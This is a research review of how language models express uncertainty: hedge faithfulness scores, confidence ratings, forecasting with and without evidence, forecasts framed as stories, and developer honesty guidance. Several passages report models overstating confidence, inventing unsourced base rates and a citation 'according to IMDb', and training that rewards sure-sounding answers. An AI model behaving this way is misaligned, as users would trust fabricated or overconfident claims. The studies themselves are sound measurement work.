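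News summaries contain other errors too. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a test in which ChatGPT misrepresented 15 percent of news items and Gemini 34 percent. These figures don't show how many of the errors involved opinions.

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a more specific checklist for grading summaries. Two of its questions are whether the summary credits claims to the same people and studies as the source, without making them sound like a wider consensus, and whether it presents a speculative idea as an established fact. A grader who answers these questions is more likely to notice the reckless budget than one who gives a single mark for accuracy.

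### Keeping the uncertainty

These tests tracked hedges, quotations and the breadth of claims, so they don't show how often summaries keep a label such as "scenario, not a forecast". Such a label is probably at least as easy to lose, because it often appears only once, at the top of a passage, while summaries tend to keep concrete details like the invented ones it covers.

Some AI assistants store notes about past conversations, and *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that they can record a tentative remark as fact. Instructing the system to preserve how sure the speaker was considerably reduced the resulting mistakes, and it didn't make the assistant doubt statements that were properly confident. The paper recommends keeping the tentative wording itself instead of tagging the fact as uncertain.

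This instruction worked much better than Peters and Chin-Yee's request to avoid inaccuracies. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is loose, but the memory instruction specified exactly what to keep. For a scenario, a user could ask the assistant to keep every "if", every hedge and every sign that an event is imaginary. The writer of the original can help by putting that sign in the sentence that describes the event, as in "In this imagined earthquake, 61 fires break out in the first hour." The assistant could still drop the first four words from a summary, but it would have to change the sentence to do so.

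## Do a model's hedges follow its own confidence?

An assistant that summarises a report can copy the report's hedges. When it answers from its training alone, it has no hedges to copy, so the model itself determines whether the answer is "Woody Allen directed it" or "I think Woody Allen directed it". Ideally, the model would say "I think" when it is unsure. Researchers can test this by asking the same question many times, because a model that keeps changing its answer is probably guessing, as one did when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

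Most models' hedges match their internal confidence only loosely. Training can improve the match a lot, but even a perfectly matched hedge shows only how consistently a model repeats a claim, which is a poor guide to whether evidence supports it.

### Measuring the match

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a score called faithfulness, which compares two numbers for each assertion in an answer.

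The first is internal confidence. The researchers ask the question 20 more times and count how many new answers contradict the assertion. If two do, internal confidence is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. Answers that differ only in detail, such as "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii", don't count as contradictions.

The second is decisiveness, or how sure the sentence sounds. Another language model estimates, from the wording alone, how probable a reader would think the assertion is.

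Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two. Suppose a user asks about an obscure film and the assistant replies, "It may be a French film, and Paul Maret almost certainly directed it." (The film and the director are invented.)

| Assertion | Contradictions in 20 answers | Internal confidence | Decisiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is French | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maret directed it | 14 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

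The average gap is 0.5, so the answer scores 0.5. The assistant hedged a claim that it would nearly always repeat if asked again, and it sounded sure of the other claim even though it would usually contradict that one.

The judge is a weak point in this method. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared judges' scores with people's ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was only 0.21 with the original instructions for the judge and 0.67 with their improved ones. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, found that the original method was typically off by about 17 points out of 100, even with GPT-5 as the judge. A small model they trained for the task was off by about 7. They discarded ratings far from the average, so real readers probably vary more than these figures reflect.

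### What a score of 0.5 means

Averaging faithfulness over all of a model's answers favours models with high internal confidence. If a model always sounds certain, its average faithfulness equals its average internal confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 scores 0.8.

To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence and give each bin equal weight. They call the resulting score conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, and its average across all ten bins is 0.5.

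Researchers therefore usually take 0.5 to mean that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, but unrelated wording can also score higher. The table gives the scores that some simple strategies would get if internal confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always sound certain | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin between a decisiveness of 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| Pick any decisiveness from 0 to 1 at random | 0.67 |
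| Always sound 50 percent sure | 0.75 |
| Match decisiveness to internal confidence | 1.00 |

A model that put "maybe" in every sentence could score about 0.75 without showing readers which sentences to doubt. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more often. To rule this out, researchers also have to check whether the hedges appear on the claims the model is less confident about.

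### How well models do

In the 2024 tests, GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions without hedges when the prompt didn't ask for them, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges, most scores were still below 0.6, and the best was 0.70. Even the best combinations of model and prompt showed only a weak correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence.

Scores haven't risen much since. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, all with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. These scores come from a revised cMFG that corrects for models whose internal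 confidence covers a narrow range. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

#### Confidence ratings

Even when models are asked to rate their confidence, the ratings may only weakly match their internal confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 openly available models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the rating with the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer. The average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation that low, one measure explains only about 2 percent of the variation in the other.

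The study included base models, which only predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers trained further to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models often reported higher confidence than the base models. The typical gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for base models. Many of their ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, and if every answer is rated 9, the ratings can't help readers tell which answers to doubt.

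#### A private code?

A model's hedges could still be useful if the model had its own consistent meaning for each one. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its internal confidence was about 0.8, people could learn to read "perhaps" that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistent meanings in 13 models by calculating the average internal confidence behind each hedge.

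The codes they found were unstable. Someone who had learned GPT-5's code from one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by about 11 points on similar questions and by 26 on a different kind of task. The hedges were also close in meaning. Models ranked them in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but for most models this was largely because unhedged sentences were distinct from hedged ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when the researchers left out unhedged sentences. So whether a model hedges at all is probably more informative than which hedge it uses.

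#### Hedges and correct answers

Hedges do better in some studies that compare them with correctness instead of internal confidence. *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* (2025) tested 80 models on a difficult exam. The models' wording predicted which answers were right better than their token probabilities or stated percentages did.

Instructions also affect how well a model's hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works. The model sounded surer of a correct answer than of an incorrect one about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Instructing it to hedge when uncertain raised this to 67 percent. These hedges help a reader somewhat, but many wrong answers still sound at least as sure as right ones.

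### Why models hedge badly

Part of the cause is the text models learn from. People who don't know who directed a film rarely write an article about it, so most sentences about directors state the name without hedging. A model that imitates those sentences will sound sure even when it has seen too little about a film to settle on one name.

Later training can reward the same habit. Developers train a model towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Suppose raters who can't check the facts give sure-sounding answers 8 points and hedged ones 6. The model scores higher by sounding sure on every question, even those it would answer differently if asked again. Benchmarks that give no points for "I don't know" add to this incentive.

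Yona and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that this training also distorts a model's internal confidence. It tends to concentrate probability on the model's most likely answer. Asked who directed a film, a model that once split its answers between three directors may now name the same one almost every time. Its measured confidence rises although it has learned nothing new about the film.

But later training can also help. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions when the prompt asked for hedges, probably because they follow instructions better.

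Developers can't simply write a set of well-hedged examples either, because whether "I'm not sure" is appropriate depends on the model. Training a model to say this about a fact it always gets right teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. The examples also go out of date as training changes what the model can answer.

### Attempts to fix it

#### Prompts

The simplest way to make a model's hedges better match its confidence is to ask it to hedge. In *MetaFaith*, which covered 16 models and ten sets of questions, average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without such a request. A plain request raised scores by up to 0.2, and its exact wording made little difference. The researchers then had a language model write prompts that told the tested models to reflect on their own confidence, which improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent. People preferred the resulting answers to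 those from a plain request 83 percent of the time.

Some of that gain may come from hedging more often, since a model can score well above 0.5 that way. When Liu and Cohan used a prompt of this kind, average confidence differed even less from one hedge to another, so a model's choice between "probably" and "possibly" was an even weaker sign of its confidence.

Methods that aim to match a model's confidence to its accuracy can make its hedges much less faithful to that confidence. In *MetaFaith*, two such methods cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21.

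#### Fine-tuning on faithfully hedged answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built training examples from the model's own answers so that the examples would not be outdated. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often the others contradicted each one. They then added a hedge that matched the resulting confidence, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, and trained the model on the hedged answers.

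On PopQA, three small models' scores rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy fell by less than four percentage points for the one model whose accuracy was reported.

In one of their examples, the original model was asked who directed *Two of Us* and named Bruce Beresford without a hedge. When asked to hedge, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb", although the test didn't involve looking anything up. After training, it wrote that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. This hedge fairly reflects the uncertainty of a model that gives a different name each time, but naming someone who probably wasn't the director is a strange way to answer the question.

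On PopQA, more than half of this model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", which can also mislead readers. A reader who sees "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*" will assume that something rules Michell out, but the model has no stable answer. "I don't know who directed it" would be much clearer.

#### Reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training strengthens the ones that earn the most reward. Their model attached a confidence number to each sentence and earned reward when the number matched its internal confidence. It also earned reward for correct answers, calibration and keeping to the format.

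The researchers added a second signal by asking the model to predict what share of its numbers would match. If it predicted 0.9 and the true share was 0.5, its self-assessment scored 1 − (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.84. When an answer's numbers matched better than average, training reinforced it more by multiplying that part of its advantage by 1 plus the self-assessment score, here 1.84. Another model then turned the numbers into hedges.

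They compared this method with the others on ten sets of questions, using the revised cMFG.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
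| Reinforcement learning with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The last row gives scores for the numbers. After the numbers were converted into hedges, the scores were 0.82 and 0.83, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.70. The method worked about equally well at low and high confidence, so the gain can't come just from hedging everything. The training used only 2,000 questions from PopQA, yet the improvement carried over to subjects such as mathematics.

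But Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, about twice as many as the trained Llama model. Someone who needs the right answer should prefer Gemini, even though its hedges are worse. Liu and colleagues warn that better self-assessment doesn't replace checking the facts.

Training also risks teaching a shortcut. Yona and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Its hedges would look faithful on a test like PopQA, where rare names and low confidence often go together, but it could fail to hedge when it can't answer a question about a famous person.

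### Consistency is not evidence

If a model's hedges are faithful, "I am confident" means that it would probably give the same answer again. Its admissions of doubt are then useful too, because an answer that changes with every attempt is probably a guess. Users can roughly check how consistent an answer is by asking the same question in several new conversations.

An answer that a model gives consistently is harder to interpret, because models also repeat mistakes. In 2024, Yona and colleagues imagined a model that had learned false claims from conspiracy forums and repeated them every time. If it were faithful to its own confidence, it would state those claims firmly. The researchers argue, correctly, that adding doubt would misrepresent the model's internal state, but most readers want to know whether the claims are true and would be better off with the doubt.

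Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and research suggests they are common. On realistic factual tests, measures of confidence are typically higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 70 to 85 percent of the time. In the paper's simulation, a model near the bottom of that range gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To cut that error rate to 5 percent by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52 percent of its correct ones.

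Scenarios raise a problem besides mistakes. Suppose a user asks about an earthquake on the Hayward Fault, and researchers then repeat the question 20 times. The results in this table are made up.

| Claim | What the 20 answers show | Internal confidence | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "61 fires break out in the first hour" | The same number every time | 1.0 | None |
| "The last major earthquake on the fault was in 1868" | The same year every time | 1.0 | Historical records |
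| "The 30-year chance is 34.3 percent" | Mostly the older figure of 33 percent | 0.2 | A new USGS study |

If a model's wording matched its confidence, it would state the 61 fires as firmly as the year 1868 and express doubt about the official percentage. A model might repeat an invented number because it appears in a widely copied story or because training has narrowed the model's range of answers, but neither reason makes the fires more likely.

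If the number of fires changed from one answer to the next, a faithful assistant would write "possibly 61 fires". That could mislead readers even more, because it sounds like a cautious estimate when nobody has estimated the number.

Internal confidence also differs from the likelihood in a forecast. If a model gives "a 34 percent chance" of the earthquake in all 20 answers, its internal confidence in that sentence is 1.0, but the forecast likelihood is still 34 percent. Giving the same answer every time doesn't show that 34 percent is a good forecast.

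Yona and colleagues recommend that hedges show where the uncertainty comes from. A user who reads "It depends on which film you mean" knows to clarify the question, while one who reads "I don't recall the director" knows to look it up. An assistant could also say where its claims come from, with "USGS calculated this figure" for the percentage and "I made up this number for the story" for the fires. Repeating the question can't reveal a claim's origin, because it only shows whether the model's answers agree. The assistant has to keep track of whether each claim came from a source, a calculation or the request for a story.

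## What stands behind a percentage from a model, and does storytelling change it?

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether dockworkers at a nearby port will strike this year, and it answers "about 30 percent". The assistant may have counted past strikes and adjusted the count based on the news, or it may have produced a number that only sounds plausible. The user can't tell which from the answer, and asking again doesn't help, because a model can repeat an invented number as reliably as a calculated one.

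Tests from 2026 suggest that current models need evidence to forecast well and that their estimates change with the wording of the question. Asking for the forecast inside a story improved GPT-4's predictions in one early experiment, but made most models' predictions worse in a larger one.

### From a base rate to 30 percent

Here is one way to reach 30 percent for the port. The numbers are made up.

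| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the base rate of three strikes in ten years | 1 − e^(−3/10) | 26% |
| Turn the probability into odds | 0.26 ÷ 0.74 | 0.35 |
| The union has called a strike vote | 0.35 × 2 | 0.70 |
| The employers have offered a pay rise | 0.70 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Turn the odds back into a probability | 0.42 ÷ 1.42 | 30% |

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called AuditForecast. Roughly speaking, it first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, searches for the inputs and computes a starting probability in code. It then looks for facts that the starting probability leaves out, gives each a multiplier and combines them by formula.

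Before using a fact, the system checks that the starting probability doesn't already include it and that it is separate from the other facts. The first check would rule out "this port has a history of strikes". Without the second, the system could count the strike vote once from the union's website and again from a newspaper, which would raise the answer from 30 to 46 percent.

Cao and colleagues compared this with the usual approach, in which a model searches freely, discusses what it found and then gives a number. They used 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. With GPT-5.4, the Brier score (the squared error of a forecast) fell from 0.134 to 0.123 on Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi, both prediction markets. The markets' own prices scored 0.149 and 0.106.

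The multipliers are still the model's judgement, but a reader can see the 2 and the 0.6 and dispute them. The formula seems to matter little for accuracy, because the score barely changed when the model combined the parts in prose instead (0.0815 against 0.0807). The gain probably comes from finding a good starting point and checking the facts.

Just telling a model to reason this way helps much less. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four older models. Asking for a base rate first improved the average Brier score by 0.011, which could be chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which resembles the multiplication in the table, worsened it by 0.030. The models were given no research, so they had to supply the base rates and multipliers from memory. The Bayesian prompt also pushed their forecasts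 further from 50 percent.

#### Where scenarios come in

Scenarios can serve as inputs to an estimate. Suppose the pay talks have a 30 percent chance of failing, and a strike is 75 percent likely if they fail and 10 percent likely if they succeed. The overall chance of a strike is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 30 percent. This calculation requires scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping, and a probability for each. A vivid account of the talks collapsing covers only one possibility and doesn't establish how likely it is.

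*AlphaBet* (2026), which describes AI agents trained to forecast, lists this kind of weighting among the calculations that agents should do in code. The list also includes simulations, such as a program that plays out the remaining games of a season thousands of times and counts the results. The instructions tell agents to use only numbers they found in their research, because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess".

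### When the reasoning is invented too

An answer can show all its reasoning and still have nothing to support it. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) prints two answers to a question about whether the authorities would close a recall of liquid egg products before October 2024. A US company had announced the recall on 30 June, and the models had to make their forecasts on 17 September.

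OpenAI's o3 wrote that 85 percent of similar recalls close within three months. It subtracted 7 points for possible delays and 3 for uncertainty, added 5 because this recall was small, and arrived at 80 percent. o3 gave no source for the 85 percent and had only a set of news summaries to work from, although its calculation looks like a base rate with adjustments.

The calculation is also inconsistent with o3's own figures. o3 wrote that three-quarters of such recalls close within 80 days, and this one had already been open for 79. Out of 100 recalls, about 25 would still be open at that point and 10 of those would close by the three-month mark, so the chance was nearer 40 percent. GPT-4o-mini gave a lower bound of 40 percent, which was higher than its upper bound of 25 percent, and a final estimate of 30 percent.

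The authorities did close the recall in time, so o3's 80 percent scored better than the more defensible 40 would have. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that this isn't unusual. In 150 runs by advanced AI agents on 30 Polymarket questions, runs with errors such as overstated evidence or unsupported jumps in probability predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them.

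Training a model only on outcomes may therefore reward bad reasoning that happened to work. Chai and colleagues instead had another language model grade each stage of a run without knowing the outcome. The grader gives marks for:

- searching for information that matters to the question
- checking how reliable the sources are
- separating facts from assumptions and considering competing scenarios
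- giving probabilities a defensible basis
- keeping accurate notes.

The reward is the average mark, from 0 to 1. If the model has made up even one fact, the reward is −1, however good the rest is.

Chai and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way. On 126 Polymarket questions, its Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.193 once it could keep structured notes, to 0.162 after it learned from example runs, and to 0.147 after training with the grader. Most of the improvement came before training with the grader. On a second set of 229 questions, that training lowered the score more, from 0.192 to 0.151. The grader can check whether a figure appeared in the search results, but a model that learns to score well with the grader might also learn to look careful.

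### With and without evidence

The most direct way to test whether a model's number depends on evidence is to remove the evidence. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what web search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026. Once the outcomes were known, they had models forecast both from the saved results and from memory alone. They could score 144 of the questions.

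| Forecaster | Brier score from memory alone | Brier score with search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 |

When the models answered from memory, without evidence, they all did worse than if they had admitted ignorance by always answering 50 percent, which scores 0.25. The test was hard because the researchers had left out questions that were nearly settled according to the market, but people most need forecasts for the questions that remained.

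The models also did worse than the market when they had evidence. When a forecast was much worse than the market's, missing information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027. An assistant's forecast may therefore depend more on what it found in its search than on which company built the model.

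Some misreadings were still striking. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when its limits allowed at most 226. Every model had the limits in its context, yet three estimated the chance at between 43 and 60 percent, compared with the market's estimate of 6 percent.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 230 events and found that all 12 forecast better with research tools. Forecasts made with the tools also improved as an event unfolded and more news appeared, while those made without them stayed equally poor throughout. In ForecastGym, scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached, even with evidence, but that test covered only two weeks.

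Tests on past events can easily make a model look better at forecasting than it is. When Tao, Li and Fan repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, with filters meant to exclude later pages, one service's results still nearly revealed the answer to 92 percent of the questions they checked. Gemini's Brier score with those results was 0.080, far better than the market's.

### Asking the question the other way round

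A strike either happens or doesn't, so a model that puts the chance of a strike at 30 percent should put the chance of no strike at 70 percent. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models about 60 invented situations, such as a student taking an exam. They asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, added the two answers and subtracted 100, so a consistent model scores 0.

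None of the models did. Fourteen had positive scores, from 4 to 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −8. Cho and Koshiyama call positive scores optimism and negative scores pessimism.

These names are misleading. A model scores +15 whether it gives success 70 percent and failure 45 percent or the reverse. A model that always gives success 90 percent and failure 10 percent scores 0, even if that is far too optimistic. A positive score means that the model gives an outcome a higher chance when the question names it. People similarly judge an event more likely after imagining it, though the cause may be different.

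The effect disappeared when the question included a base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25 percent. Models could accurately repeat a probability they were given, but made errors when they had to estimate one themselves. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias lowered its average estimate by less than 4 points.

A single added sentence had a much larger effect. For example, the models gave a founder with ten years of industry experience a far better chance of success than one with no start-up experience. Across the situations, switching between a favourable and an unfavourable sentence moved the estimate by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Some of that movement is reasonable, because experience is evidence, but without correct answers to compare against, the study can't show how much is too much. A story contains dozens of such sentences, and its author may have invented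 them all.

### How do models compare with human forecasters?

Several specialised systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best human forecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number.

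This happened faster than expected. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the most likely date for parity at November 2026. One weakness of the comparison is that the human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used a different measure that same July and estimated that the best forecasters were still ahead by about six months of AI progress.

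Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. Such a forecast may be accurate, but the evidence behind it is other people's judgement. Copying a good market price is a sensible way to answer a user's question, as long as the assistant says that it did so.

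ForecastGym hid market prices from the models, which may be one reason they look weaker there. They were also general models that read search results from a single service, without the additional components of a system like Cassi's. An ordinary chat assistant that answers without searching is even further from the top of the leaderboard.

### Forecasts inside stories

#### The Oscars experiment

In 2023 the economists Pham and Cunningham tried to get forecasts from ChatGPT by asking it for fiction (*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, 2024). They used models whose training data officially ended in September 2021 and asked about events in 2022. In one prompt they asked directly which nominee was most likely to win an Oscar, and in another they asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. They ran each prompt 100 times.

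| Award | GPT-4 correct, asked directly | GPT-4 correct, in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from refusals. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 named a single nominee only 26 times, and 19 of those answers (73 percent) were right. With the story, it named one nearly every time. The story did seem to do more than reduce refusals, because only about 22 percent of the single names GPT-4 gave for Best Actress were right when it was asked directly.

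However, there were only five awards, and asking the same question 100 times doesn't produce 100 separate forecasts. A hit rate of 100 percent six months ahead is also surprising, so some news from 2022 may have reached the model despite the official cutoff. Pham and Cunningham tried to rule this out by asking questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as lottery numbers, and ChatGPT got those wrong.

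Agreement between stories didn't mean they were right either. The older GPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons Best Supporting Actor in 83 of its 100 scenes, but Troy Kotsur won.

The researchers also asked for a speech in which Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, looks back on a year of inflation and unemployment. GPT-4's unemployment figures were fairly close to the real ones, but they were worse when the speaker was an unnamed economics professor. Telling the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine, which was true and relevant, made Powell's figures less accurate. Such news should usually help a forecaster, so the numbers may have depended more on what sounds right in a speech than on the economy.

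#### The never-wrong experts

Lu ran a larger test on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Twelve models answered 334 questions twice, with the same news summaries each time. The direct prompt asked for a careful forecast. The other prompt asked for a film script, set the day after the question's deadline, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and what probability they had given it.

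| Model | Brier score, asked directly | Brier score, as a script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script. On another 130 questions, for which Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, ten did worse and both Qwen models improved. o3's score worsened much less on these questions, from 0.138 to 0.154, which could be chance.

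But besides changing the setting, the script also described the experts' models as "NEVER wrong" on any topic, because otherwise the characters sometimes discussed how they had got the forecast wrong. This instruction encourages extreme numbers. Suppose an AI model's estimate for an event is 60 percent. If it writes a scene in which the event happened, experts who are never wrong should have seen it coming, so the character might say 95 percent. That would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.36.

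That can't be the whole explanation, because the two Claude models became too cautious in the scripts, giving about 50 percent to events that happened 80 percent of the time. The script also had to be shorter than 150 words, while the direct prompt included instructions to start from base rates and weigh the arguments on both sides. Lu's results therefore show that this script produced worse forecasts, but not that fiction was the cause.

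The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 often refused to answer Pham and Cunningham's direct questions, so asking for a story could produce predictions they couldn't otherwise get. Lu's models generally answered when asked directly, so the story could only make their forecasts worse.

A fair test would keep the news, the reasoning steps and the length the same and change only the setting. The closest existing test may be in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, where asking for a simulated dialogue made forecasts slightly worse and asking for hypothetical scenarios made them slightly better. Both differences could be due to chance. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Lu's test with 2026 models, so it isn't known whether they would lose as much accuracy.

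### Does the model keep track of what it invented?

A model's internal activity reflects the kind of text it is processing. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, fed passages to Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained simple classifiers to predict each passage's type from that activity. The best score was 0.98 out of 1 for five types, including narrative, explanation and computer code, and 0.71 for eight overlapping types of web page, such as news reports and opinion pieces.

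*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that the internal activity of four open models also carries some information about the kind of event coming next in a story. For events further ahead, predictions from this activity were not reliably better than predictions from the text alone.

Knowing that a passage is a story is not enough to know which of its claims are false. A realistic scenario mixes the invented 61 fires with the real name of the Hayward Fault, and a signal for "narrative" covers both. The model's internal signal for truth can't be relied on to separate them either, since it held steady in one role-play study and flipped in another.

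Suppose an assistant writes the earthquake story, and the user then asks how many fire engines the city should buy. The story is still part of the text that the model works from, so the model could use the 61 fires in its calculation as if they were data.

Models do carry related mistakes forward in their notes. In ForecastGym, models kept notes between forecasts, and before a decision by Norway's central bank in September 2026, all four stressed in their notes that inflation was softening. Their estimates of the chance of a rate rise drifted down while the market's went up, and the bank raised rates. Assistants that store notes about past conversations have also recorded tentative remarks as facts. These cases involve misread evidence and dropped qualifiers, so they don't show how often a model reuses a number from a story. But if a model's notes mention the 61 fires without the words "in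 this story", nothing in the notes marks the fires as invented.

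## What should an answer that holds both look like, and how can it be tested?

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, and both documents ask for honesty about uncertainty. An assistant can follow that advice and still leave a reader unsure whether a number came from a source or was imagined. To keep estimates and scenarios apart, the assistant also has to choose how to order them, how to label them and how to use numbers in each. Tests with readers can show whether those choices work.

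### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training. An outside summary with the same title lists "calibrated" among its standards of honesty.

Anthropic also separates sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives playing devil's advocate and playing a character as examples of performative assertion, which he counts among the cases where saying something false isn't dishonest.

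In an answer about the Hayward Fault, "The 30-year chance is 34.3 percent" is a sincere assertion, while "Within an hour 61 fires are burning" is a performative one if the user asked for a story. This distinction works only if both the user and the assistant know that a story has begun. If the user asked only how bad an earthquake could be, the assistant may mean the fires as an illustration while the user takes them for a finding. Stories can also contain sincere assertions, since readers will reasonably believe a story that says the fault last ruptured in 1868.

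OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, used to give more specific advice. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to express uncertainty when it would or should change what the user does, and listed predictions as one source of uncertainty. By default, models were to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. If much of an answer was uncertain, the model could explain this next to the uncertain part or at the end.

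This advice suits a half-remembered fact better than a forecast. A reader who sees "I think it was 1868" knows to check the date, but "The port might close" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 60 percent one. A warning at the end also comes late for a reader who has already pictured the closure. OpenAI's default is easier to defend when a model is rating its confidence in its own answers, because those ratings are often poor. An official figure such as 34.3 percent doesn't have that problem, so the assistant should state it as a number.

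The 2025 version also asked for round numbers and ranges when a quantity is uncertain. In one example, OpenAI accepted "100-150 species" as the number of large animals that died out in the last ice age and rejected "127 species". That is good advice for estimates, but it backfires on invented numbers, because "about 60 fires" sounds more like an estimate than "61 fires" does.

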